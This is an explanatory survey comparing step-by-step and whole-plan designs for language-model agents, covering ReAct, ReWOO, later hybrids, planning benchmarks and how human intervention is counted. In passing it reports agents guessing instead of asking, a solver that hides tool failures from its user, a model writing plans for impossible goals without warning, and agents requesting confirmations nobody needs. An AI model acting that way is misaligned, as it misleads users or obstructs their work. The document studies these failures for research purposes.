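# Step-by-step and whole-task planning in language-model agents, and how much human correction they need

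## How language-model agents plan, and the ways people step in

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools (a web browser, a calendar, a programmer's command line), sees the results, and repeats this until it stops or someone stops it. People use agents to write and test software, search the web, fill in forms and buy things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models, defines an agent more loosely as any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

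Agents plan in two basic ways. In reactive planning, the model chooses only its next action, looks at the result, and chooses again. In global planning, the model writes a plan for the whole task before acting and then carries it out. ReAct, a design from 2022, gave reactive planning its usual form, and ReWOO, from 2023, did the same for global planning. Many working systems mix the two. In either case, agents stop to ask questions or wait for permission, and users interrupt them, correct them, and sometimes finish the job by hand. How much help an agent gets depends partly on how it plans, but also on what goes wrong and whether anyone notices.

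### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to work as an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, rules on when to ask the user for permission, a description of the working folder, and the user's request. The model then produces either a tool call or a message to the user. If it produces a tool call, such as a command to list some files, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message to the user.

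When an agent's loop halts and control returns to the user, the agent's last message may report finished work or ask a question. Anyone who counts an agent's stops has to read these messages to tell which kind each one is.

The prompt also serves as the agent's memory. It grows with every pass through the loop, and because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces long histories with shorter substitutes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the harness, which handles details like this, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model gets measurably further in a better harness.

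### The next action or the whole plan

Write g for the user's goal, o₀ for what the agent sees at the start, aₜ for its action at step t, and oₜ for the result of that action. The model is then a function π, which researchers call a policy. A reactive agent computes

aₜ = π(g, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

afresh at every step. A global planner computes

p = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = π(g, o₀)

once, and an executor turns the steps s₁ to sₙ into actions. The executor can be another model or a few lines of ordinary code. No result from the run itself enters the formula for p.

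Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Book the usual room for Thursday at two and invite everyone." The agent can search the calendar, book rooms, look people up in the staff directory and send invitations. But another team has already booked the room for that hour, and "everyone" could mean either the six people on the manager's project or the forty in the department.

A reactive agent might first search past meetings and find that the last eight were in room 4B. It tries to book 4B and gets a refusal. The refusal is in the prompt when the model chooses its next action, so the agent can search for another room, and it finds 5A free. It then searches the directory for "everyone" and gets a project list and a department list. The model can then ask the manager or pick a list, and nothing in the loop forces it to ask.

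A global planner writes four steps at the start: find the usual room, book it, fetch the department list, send the invitations. The third step assumes that "everyone" means everyone on the department list, a choice the model made before it had seen that there were two lists. When the booking fails, an executor that only follows the plan goes on to the next step, and forty people receive an invitation to a room that another team is using. An advantage of the written plan is that the manager could have read it before anything went out and noticed the mistake from the words "department list".

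### Mixed forms

The obvious repair is to let the planner see results and revise. After step k, it computes a new plan for what remains:

p′ = π(g, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ).

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* that a replanner has the same history available as a reactive agent at the same step. The two differ in when the model reads that history. Most of the mixed forms differ in what triggers the model to read it.

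An agent can replan after every step by writing out the whole remaining plan, carrying out its first step, then writing the plan again. This lets the agent take the end of the task into account at each step, but replanning requires as many model calls as reactive planning, and longer outputs.

Planning a whole task and replanning only when a step fails uses far fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) than planning step by step. Otani and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 3,000 questions whose answers require a series of lookups in a database or in Wikipedia. They used four models, all from 2025, and kept the tools and worked examples the same for both approaches. On one of the database sets, GPT-4.1-mini answered 80.4% of questions correctly with whole plans and 80.6% step by step, but planning step by step took about 119,000 input tokens per question,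 against 44,000 for whole plans. Across the experiments, whole plans typically needed a half to a third of the tokens, with no consistent loss of accuracy. The difference in accuracy varied considerably by model and question set. Qwen3-235B did almost 10 points better step by step on the Wikipedia questions, while Gemini-3-Flash did 17 points worse that way on one database set.

Gemini's trouble coincided with repeated calls. Working step by step, it made the same call with the same arguments more than once in 45.5% of the Wikipedia tasks, compared with 5.9% when it wrote whole plans. In the design guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) warn of this weakness in reactive agents. But GPT-4.1-mini repeated calls in 0.6% of tasks under either approach, so the weakness seems to depend on the model at least as much as on reactive planning.

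These conditions also suited a planner that replans only after a failure. The questions had definite answers, and the harness could detect when a tool found nothing because the tool returned nothing. But many results spoil a plan without looking like errors. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) handles these by replanning when a result is unexpected. Its agent writes up to five actions at a time and adds a short prediction of the result to most of them ("You move the glass cup to the oven"). After each action, the harness compares the prediction with the actual result. If they match closely enough, the next action goes ahead. Otherwise, the harness discards the rest of the batch and the model plans again from the current state. Actions that only gather information carry no prediction, because their results can't be known in advance.

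On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the reactive version averaged 88.8 points out of 100. Batches averaged 83.6 without checks and 88.6 with them, and batches with checks used roughly two thirds as many tokens as the reactive version. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version that replanned only when the environment reported a failure. It scored lower than the version that replanned on surprise, by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 5.2 on a set of simulated science tasks, which gives some idea of how much goes wrong without an error message.

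An agent can also split the work by level, with a planner that sets subgoals and a reactive loop that pursues each one. In the room example, "secure a room for Thursday at two" would be a single subgoal, and the loop could try 4B, fail and book 5A without changing the rest of the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this arrangement for complicated tasks, and suggest that a verifier, either a person or a second model, check the plan before execution starts.

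Chen and colleagues conclude that committing to a plan early makes an agent more coherent but also more likely to fail when it meets something the plan left out, and that the right balance depends on how uncertain the environment is. That sounds right, but they also say that the idea still hasn't had a clean test.

Roboticists had much the same argument decades ago. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, at first executed its plans without monitoring them, and almost all plans of any significant length failed because of problems such as slipping wheels and measurement errors, according to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described a remedy in which one program, STRIPS, wrote the plan and another, PLANEX1, checked before every action which part of it still applied.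 In Fikes's example, the robot finds two boxes already side by side and skips the push planned for them. Later it meets a closed door, and STRIPS plans a detour. Brooks (1987), in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next*, went further and suggested that robots might not need planners at all, but granted that evidence from working systems would have to settle the question.

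### What goes wrong

It helps to keep three kinds of trouble apart, because they call for different remedies.

An execution error occurs when an agent's intended action is right but the action it takes is wrong, such as entering Tuesday instead of Thursday when making a booking. The agent can correct this without human help if it checks its work.

An unexpected outcome is a result that the plan, or the model's last piece of reasoning, did not allow for, such as the refusal for room 4B. The agent did nothing wrong there, but it now needs a different plan. Reactive planning and the various kinds of replanning are worth the extra work in such cases.

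An underspecified instruction leaves the intended result open. "The usual room" is specific enough because the calendar shows which room it is. "Everyone" is underspecified if neither the calendar nor the directory shows which group the manager has in mind. The agent must then ask or guess, and watching results closely will not help. If the agent invites the whole department, the tool reports forty invitations sent, as the agent predicted, so a check for surprises passes even if the guess was wrong. Zhu and colleagues themselves caution that a result can match the prediction without showing that the strategy was correct.

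In practice, the kinds overlap. When 4B turns out to be unavailable, the agent needs to know whether the manager cares more about the room or the hour, a question that had not come up when the manager gave the instruction. People often discover their own preferences this way. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working through 400 web tasks alongside an agent. Some participants asked for toothpaste and realised that they wanted a particular brand only when they saw the agent about to choose another. Others stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing, kept repeating the same steps, or could not operate a drop-down menu.

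### Counting human intervention

A human intervention is any point at which a person answers, approves, rejects, corrects, interrupts or takes over. Researchers mostly count four forms.

| Form | In the room example | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The agent asks whom "everyone" includes | Questions per task, or the share of stops that are questions |
| Approval | The manager confirms the list before the invitations go out | Share of actions with human approval, or share of sessions that run without it |
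| Interruption | The manager sees "department list" on the screen and halts the agent | Share of turns that the user cuts short |
| Takeover | The manager books the room by hand | Human actions relative to agent actions, and how often the agent gets control back |

A turn here is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.

Guo and colleagues give formulas for measuring takeovers, treating each unbroken stretch of human actions as one event. Intervention frequency is the number of events divided by all actions, human and agent together. Intensity is the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions. The handback rate is the share of events after which the agent acts again. If the agent takes six actions, the manager takes two to correct the guest list, and the agent takes two more to finish, frequency is 1/10,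 intensity is 2/8 and the handback rate is 1. If the agent instead takes eight actions and the manager completes the last two, frequency and intensity stay the same, but the handback rate is 0. If the manager only answered the agent's question, that would not change any of these numbers, because the formulas count only the actions a person takes in the task.

So a low count on one measure may only mean that people helped in another way. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, tend to approve each action in advance and therefore rarely need to interrupt. How often and when people step in also depends on their temperament. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four styles. The "hands-off" group rarely stepped in at any stage, while the "takeover" group stepped in late and tended to keep control.

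Even an accurate count of zero interventions is ambiguous. If the room-booking agent finishes without a question, approval or interruption, it may have found an old message that makes clear who "everyone" is. It may also have guessed the project list and been right, or guessed the department list and been wrong, in which case the manager finds out from forty replies after the count has closed. The success rate (the share of runs that pass the task's own test) reveals the wrong guess only if the test checks the guest list, not just whether a meeting exists. A lucky guess passes either test on a single run, so distinguishing luck from competence requires many runs or a look at what the agent had read.

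A high number of interventions is also hard to interpret, because agents ask for confirmation that nobody needs. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more informative because they include success rates. Interventions per session fell over the same months that the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. A more reliable test would deliberately leave a necessary fact out of the instructions, so the experimenter would know that an agent that didn't ask for it was guessing.

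## ReAct and ReWOO: deciding each step or writing the plan first

ReAct and ReWOO began as prompting methods. Researchers showed an existing language model a few worked examples in a particular format, and the model imitated that format on new tasks. The examples in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) mix written thoughts with actions and their results, while those in *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) contain only a plan and its tool calls, without results.

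The scores reported for ReAct and ReWOO are now out of date. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct mostly with PaLM-540B, a Google model, and Xu and colleagues tested ReWOO with GPT-3.5. On the household simulation ALFWorld, ReAct's best prompt solved 71% of games, well below the score of Zhu and colleagues' reactive agent in 2026. Both designs are still used. NVIDIA's *ReWOO Agent* documents a ready-made version for developers, *ParaAgent* (2026) uses both designs as baselines for agents that make several tool calls at once, and *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a setup that passes its plans to a ReAct loop.

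### A household task under ReAct

In ALFWorld, an agent types commands such as "go to", "open", "take" and "clean", and the simulator replies with a line of text. ReAct enlarges this set of commands, A, to A ∪ L, where L is everything the model could write in ordinary language. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing in the simulated house, and the simulator replies only "OK." But the thought stays in the prompt, so the model reads it again before every later action.

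Yao and colleagues print a run in which the agent must put a clean knife on a countertop in a kitchen with 25 numbered places. In its first thought, the model plans the whole task: find and take a knife, clean it in the sink, and put it on a countertop. In its second, it lists the places where knives tend to be and decides to check them one by one. The agent then visits six cabinets and three drawers. Six of these are closed, and it doesn't open any of them. It finds a knife on the second countertop, writes that it must take it, and does so. It then writes that it must go to the sink, where it cleans the knife. After a final thought about putting the knife down, it goes to the first countertop and leaves the knife there. The run takes 16 actions and five thoughts.

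The first thought is a plan for the whole task, so even the standard example of reactive planning includes some global planning. But the model can follow or ignore this plan at each step, because no executor carries it out. The plan also doesn't include the location where the model will find the knife.

Yao and colleagues also ran the same game with an agent that wrote no thoughts. This agent found the knife sooner, on its second move. It then walked to another countertop and tried to clean the knife in a sink at the other end of the kitchen. The simulator returned "Nothing happens." The agent tried to pick up a second knife, then the one it was already holding, then tried to clean it again, and kept repeating these actions. The failure message was in the prompt every time, but nothing there stated that the agent had its knife and now needed to be at the sink.

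For the full comparison, the researchers wrote out three example runs for each of six types of task, put two in each prompt, and tried all six ordered pairs on 134 new games. They also tested the same prompts with the thoughts deleted. ReAct solved 57% of games on average, 48% with its worst set of prompts and 71% with its best. Without thoughts, the best set solved 45%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products, thoughts raised the share of correct purchases from 30.1% to 40.0%. Expert human shoppers reached 59.6%.

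Thoughts helped much less with looking up facts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, ReAct got 27.4% exactly right, compared with 25.7% for the version without thoughts. A model that reasoned from memory, without using Wikipedia, got 29.4%.

To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs, split evenly between ReAct and the memory-only method and between right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the memory-only failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct's failures came from faulty reasoning (47%), searches that returned nothing useful (23%) and answers that were right but didn't match the official wording (29%). One frequent reasoning error was repeating the same thought and action over and over. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because they always had the model choose the likeliest next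 token. That may have contributed, but the repeated calls that Otani and colleagues counted in Gemini-3-Flash show that the problem persisted after PaLM.

### Editing the agent's thoughts

Because a ReAct agent rereads its thoughts, a person can steer it by editing them. Yao and colleagues tried this on one ALFWorld game, which the agent had failed after writing a false sentence at step 17. When a person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a thought at step 23, the agent succeeded. The person would otherwise have had to type tens of actions. Google Research's *ReAct* (2022), a blog post about the work, says that editing thoughts enables "new forms of human-machine collaboration".

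Yao and colleagues demonstrated the edits in only one game and left a systematic study for later. The edits were short, but the person had to read the run closely enough to find the false sentence and know enough about the task to write useful hints. A count of edits doesn't measure that reading or knowledge. Guo and colleagues' takeover formulas might not count the edits at all, since the agent still carried out every action in the task.

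The manager in the room-booking example could correct the written plan before the agent acted on it. In a reactive run, a false thought appears only when the agent reaches that step, and the agent may act on it a second later. To correct it, the person has to be watching or be able to rewind the run. Rewinding is easy in a simulated kitchen but much harder once invitations have gone out.

### ReWOO's plan with blanks

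ReWOO stands for "reasoning without observation". A planner (a language model) writes all the steps, a worker runs the tools, and a solver (a second call to a language model) reads everything and answers. Xu and colleagues' main device is the placeholder, a name such as #E1 that later steps can use to refer to a result that doesn't exist yet.

In one example from the ReWOO paper, the question is who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. The planner wrote the first two columns below before any tool had run, and the worker filled in the third.

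| Placeholder | Planned tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| #E1 | Look up Jon Raymond Polito in Wikipedia | A biography that names several films, including *The Rocketeer* and *The Crow* |
| #E2 | Ask a language model for the name of the 1989 comic book, given #E1 | *The Rocketeer* |
| #E3 | Look up "#E2 film version" in Wikipedia | An article on the film, which credits the comic's character to Dave Stevens |
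| #E4 | Ask a language model who made #E2, given #E3 | Dave Stevens |

The solver then received the question, the plan, the four results and an instruction to treat the evidence with caution. It answered "Dave Stevens".

Placeholders let a fixed plan use facts that the planner didn't have when it wrote the plan. The worker can search for *The Rocketeer* even though the planner hadn't linked it to the question. But the steps stay the same whatever the results are, and this plan has no step for checking whether the comic in #E2 dates from 1989.

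The article in #E3 mentions that Stevens sold the film rights in 1983. The comic is almost certainly *The Crow*, which James O'Barr began publishing in 1989 and which also appears in the Polito biography. Xu and colleagues also print a ReAct run on this question. That agent could have changed course at any step, but it listed both films in a thought, looked up *The Rocketeer*, received the same article with the same date, and also answered "Dave Stevens".

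### Where the token savings come from

A reactive agent's harness sends the whole history to the model again at every step, and Xu and colleagues work out what this costs. Let C be the length of the instructions in tokens, S the length of the worked examples, Q the length of the question and k the number of steps. To keep the formula short, suppose that every step adds the same number of tokens, m. A ReAct agent then reads

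k(C + S + Q) + m · k(k − 1)/2

tokens in total. The first term is the fixed material, which the model reads k times. The second is the history: the second call rereads one step, the third rereads two, and so on. ReWOO calls its planner once and its solver once, and only the planner needs the examples, so it reads about

2C + S + 2Q + k · m.

A five-step task uses 8,250 tokens under ReAct and 2,500 under ReWOO, assuming 200 tokens of instructions, 1,000 of examples, 50 for the question and 200 per step. A ten-step task uses 21,500 and 3,500. The gap widens because ReAct's history term grows with the square of the number of steps, while ReWOO's total grows linearly. These formulas exclude tokens used by tools that are themselves language models, such as those behind #E2 and #E4, but Xu and colleagues included those tokens when they measured real usage.

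On HotpotQA, ReAct used 9,795 tokens per question and ReWOO used 1,986. At the prices of the time, a thousand questions cost $19.59 with ReAct and $3.97 with ReWOO. Much of the difference came from the six worked examples. ReAct processed them about five times per question, and its versions contained long passages from Wikipedia. An agent that needs no worked examples would save less by planning ahead, which fits the smaller savings Otani and colleagues found in 2026.

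### When every tool fails

ReWOO was also slightly more accurate on HotpotQA, scoring 42.4% against ReAct's 40.8% when GPT-4 judged whether answers meant the same as the official ones. The "4% accuracy improvement" in the paper's abstract is this 1.6-point gap expressed as a ratio. With 1,000 questions, a gap this small could easily be chance. When answers had to match exactly, ReAct led by 32.2% to 30.4%. Across six public question sets, ReWOO led by an average of 4.4 points and used 64% fewer tokens.

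These question sets were a weak test of planning, however, because GPT-3.5 could already answer many of the questions on its own. When asked directly, with no tools or examples, it scored 37.8% on HotpotQA and 80.6% on the trivia set TriviaQA. Its TriviaQA score was lower with both designs, at 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct.

Xu and colleagues then made every tool call return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 40.8 points, to zero, while ReWOO's fell by 29.2 points, to 13.2%. The reactive design lost more accuracy, contrary to the common view that fixed plans are more fragile. Del Rosario and colleagues, for example, call a static, one-shot plan "inherently brittle".

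The explanation seems to be how a run ends in each design. ReWOO's worker carries out every planned step whether or not the results are useful, and the solver then has to answer, from memory if necessary. A ReAct agent finishes only when the model gives a final answer. Xu and colleagues describe a common sequence in which one tool fails, the agent tries a second, that fails too, and the agent goes back to the first, continuing this way until it runs out of room in the prompt.

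A simple limit on the number of steps might have removed much of ReAct's disadvantage. Yao and colleagues had already tried one. If their agent had no answer after seven steps, the harness stopped searching Wikipedia and used the most common of 21 answers the model gave from memory. In normal conditions, this raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 27.4% to 35.1%. ReWOO's 13.2% is also well below the 37.8% that the same model scored when asked directly, so a plan full of failed lookups apparently made its answers worse.

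The test also leaves out the situation in which reactive planning should help, where one tool fails and an agent that sees the failure can use another. In the test, all the tools fail permanently, so the agent has no alternative. The result therefore shows that an agent needs a way to stop, but provides little evidence about how well fixed plans handle unexpected events.

Xu and colleagues' reading of 100 ordinary failures from each design is more informative about that. They found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's, and 18 of ReAct's failed runs had hit the length limit. ReWOO more often failed because Wikipedia returned nothing relevant (29 against 20) or because the final answer was wrong despite the right evidence (11 against 3). In a typical ReWOO failure, the plan was to look up a person and extract their age from the page, but the page didn't give an age. This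 is the ordinary brittleness Del Rosario and colleagues have in mind.

Some plans survive such a gap by luck. In one example, the question was which artist featured on a single by Melanie C and later died in a car accident. The first step, a Wikipedia search for Melanie C, found no page. The second step prompted a language model for the artist's name, given that empty result, and the model correctly named Lisa Lopes from memory. The remaining steps then worked, but they would have run just as smoothly with the wrong name.

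A run that ends without an answer may be better for the user than a wrong answer, though both lower accuracy equally. Someone can see when a ReAct agent is stuck in a loop and step in. ReWOO's solver is instructed to give the answer "directly with no extra words", so its user may never learn that the tools were down. Neither agent had an action for asking a person questions in these experiments.

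Xu and colleagues acknowledge that planning without seeing results becomes impractical for some tasks. In their ALFWorld example, the agent must put a vase in a safe, in a room full of drawers, shelves and cabinets. A planner that can't see results has to write a plan that searches every place the vase might be. For the knife task, the plan would have to cover up to 25 places, while the ReAct agent stopped searching at the eleventh.

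### Did the thoughts do the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, doubted that ReAct's success came from reasoning. In its ALFWorld prompts, the two worked examples are always of the same type as the new task. An agent told to clean a knife, for example, has just read two complete runs in which someone cleans an object and puts it somewhere, so it may mostly be copying them.

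Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changed the examples and left the rest of ReAct alone. In one version they gathered all of an example's thoughts into a single passage at the start. In another they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, stock encouragement that had nothing to do with the task. In a third, both examples came from a different type of task. These are the shares of ALFWorld games that the agents solved, in per cent:

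| Model | Original ReAct prompt | Thoughts all at the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

In the last column, the success rates of all four models fell sharply, even though the task types share up to 80% of their actions and a person who had watched someone cool a tomato could work out how to clean one. In a related test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere but the task was to put two there. Replacing the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%, although the other models were less affected.

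The evidence is weaker for Verma and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. Placebo thoughts did about as well as real ones for the two GPT-3.5 models and better for GPT-4, but they nearly halved the score of Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test. This suggests that the importance of the content depends on the model. GPT-4 and Opus also played only 60 games each, so four games change a score by almost seven percentage points.

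Some of the original results also count against that conclusion. Yao and colleagues ran a version of ReAct whose thoughts could only restate the goal and the current subgoal. It averaged 48%, against 57% for full thoughts, with the same examples. In the knife game, this version set out to find "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop without cleaning it, and then kept trying to put it down again. The main comparison, between versions with and without thoughts, also used the same example runs for both. Similar examples may explain why both versions worked as well as they did, but they can't by themselves explain the gap between them.

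The critique also does not apply to the reactive loop itself. When all the thoughts came at the start, the agent still took one action at a time and saw each result. But it now had a general outline of the whole task before its first action, and this helped three of the four models a lot. This supports combining an outline with step-by-step action.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) extends their earlier critique to WebShop and more models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1-8B, and reaches the same conclusions. Bhambri and colleagues stress the burden on whoever writes the prompt. If an agent works only when someone has already written out a nearly identical task, a person has done part of the agent's planning in advance, and no count of questions or interruptions during the run will include that work. Yao and colleagues annotated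 18 runs for ALFWorld's six types of task. The burden may be a little lighter than the critique implies, since three of the models did about as well as before when Verma and colleagues gave them one example of every type, though someone still has to know what the types are.

Current agents depend less on such examples, and the Codex prompt described earlier has no separate part for them. The extreme sensitivity in the table above was found in models from 2023 and 2024 and may not apply to current ones. Even with current agents, a sensible-looking thought before a correct action doesn't prove that the thought produced the action.

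### Plans with parallel steps and revisions

Designers who liked ReWOO's efficiency soon started to make its plan more flexible. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, kept the placeholders and used them to work out which steps could run at the same time. To find how much Microsoft's market value must grow to overtake Apple's, their system, LLMCompiler, plans two searches and a calculation. Both searches start at once because neither refers to the other, while the calculation waits for the results of both. A small dispatcher starts each step as soon as its inputs are ready, without using a language model, and the first steps can begin while the planner is still writing the later ones.

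LLMCompiler can also send results back to the planner, which then writes a new set of steps. Kim and colleagues list this and parallel calls as main differences from ReWOO. LLMCompiler answered HotpotQA questions 1.8 times as fast as ReAct, at less than a third of the cost. On a set of questions with more complex dependencies, it was up to 2.27 times as fast and up to 9% more accurate. They attribute the gain in accuracy to keeping intermediate results from interfering with the model's reasoning, since a ReAct agent sometimes repeated a call or stopped early on partial results.

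The plan-then-execute designs of 2025 and 2026 mostly build on these two changes. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a replanner that runs after each step. It receives the original plan and the history, then either continues, writes a new plan or declares the task finished. This lets the agent react to results and stop, but it brings back the repeated model calls that ReWOO set out to avoid.

*RunAgent* (2026) describes a more cautious executor. It takes a finished plan and first derives conditions that a correct execution must meet. For each step, it chooses between a language model, generated Python code and a ready-made tool, then checks the result. If the check fails, it tries again with a log of the errors. After a set number of failures, it falls back on a language model's answer so that the plan can finish. This fallback has the same weakness as the Melanie C plan, because later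 steps use a guess as if it were a result. RunAgent at least logs the errors, so a person reading the log can find the guess.

Running steps in parallel helps most on complicated tasks. *KAIJU* (2026) compares a ReAct loop with a planner that runs independent steps together, using the same tools for both. Planning adds a fixed overhead at the start, but the savings outweigh it as tasks get more complex, because the ReAct agent carries every earlier result into each new call. The comparison can't show which design needs more human help, because the researchers, to make it fair, told the ReAct agent to keep going after tool failures and never ask the user for guidance.

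Reactive agents can now make some tool calls in parallel too. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), a ReAct agent made about one tool call per round when running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 2.1 when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, often sending several at once. With Claude, it also took more rounds (14.1 against 7.4) and made about four times as many calls in all. Speed from parallel calls is therefore no longer a clear reason to prefer writing the plan first.

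Which design works best now seems to depend on the model and the measure. *Prefix Executability* (2026) compares several designs on τ³-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. With GPT-5.4, a ReAct agent given a plan to follow finished the most tasks correctly (51%), but plain ReAct scored highest on reliability during the run. With GPT-4.1, a different planning method finished the most tasks, and plain ReAct was again the most reliable. With Llama-4, three designs tied at 18%. These are single estimates without significance tests, so the order could change on another run.

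Checking the plan more often didn't clearly help either. In a separate experiment on 164 tasks, the researchers kept GPT-5.4's initial plans fixed and added a second model to verify them, with a validation budget of five. One reliability measure rose by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.030. The checks added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes.

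## Planning competition problems: can a model write a complete, correct plan?

Global planning is only worth trying if the model can write a plan that would work when nothing goes wrong. ReWOO's plans were a few lookups long, so they hardly tested this. Longer plans are harder because an early action can make a later one impossible, and one bad step can ruin everything after it. Researchers in automated planning, a field much older than language models, have standard problems for testing this ability, and for years they used these problems to argue that language models couldn't plan.

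### Three blocks on a table

These are called classical planning problems. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, define such a problem by its initial state, its goal and its domain, which lists the possible facts and actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before the agent can take it. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). If every fact in pre(a) is true in state s, taking the action produces the state

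s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time. The hand can lift a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of the block. It can put the block on the table or on another block with a clear top. Suppose C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

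| Step | Action | What must be true first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | C is in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | B is in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | A is in the hand |
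| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, and B is on C |

After step 2, a planner that pursued the goals one at a time might put A on B straight away. That achieves half the goal, but the hand then has to take A off again before it can move B.

A validator is a program that goes through a plan one action at a time, as in the table, checking each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. If a plan stacks A on B and then picks up B, the validator stops at the second of these actions because B isn't clear. One validator, VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), checked several thousand plans for an International Planning Competition. It also suggests repairs, and people planning space operations used it to find and fix faults in their plans.

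Validators and classical planners (programs that search for valid plans) read problems in a formal language called PDDL. Someone has to write the PDDL description first, and a validator can only check a plan against it.

### The case against language models as planners

PlanBench's main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Given one solved example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them. It solved only 4.3% of a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions and facts with misleading words but keeps the problems' structure. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that the models were probably retrieving plans similar to ones they had seen rather than working them out.

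They argued that models couldn't check plans reliably either. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour, and it did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers. It failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues also re-examined papers that reported success. Some used tasks whose subgoals hardly interfere with each other, and the researchers count ReAct's household games among these. In others, a person kept prompting the model until the plan was right, so the person had done the difficult part.

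An alternative, LLM-Modulo, has the model propose a plan and outside checkers test it. The checkers send their criticisms back to the model, which tries again. Any plan that passes is correct by the checkers' standards, even if the model is unreliable, but the loop may never find one. People help build and correct the domain description, but they don't have to supervise each plan.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery version. It solved 37.3% when the names were random strings, and 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems under each set of names, in about a quarter of a second each.

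The researchers also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals. It correctly identified 27 as unsolvable, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the rest. These mistakes matter for human correction because an agent that doesn't recognise an impossible task is unlikely to warn its user. An outside checker would reject the false plans. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that adding such checkers to o1 models improved their performance and guaranteed correct output.

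### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, set a much harder test, which they have since extended to newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the problems in training. These include Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, lifts carrying up to 470 passengers, and teams of planetary rovers.

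Each model received the PDDL description, a short checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains. It had one attempt per problem and no tools. VAL checked the plans. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the test again.

| System | Type | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
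| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | Unaffected |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | Unaffected |
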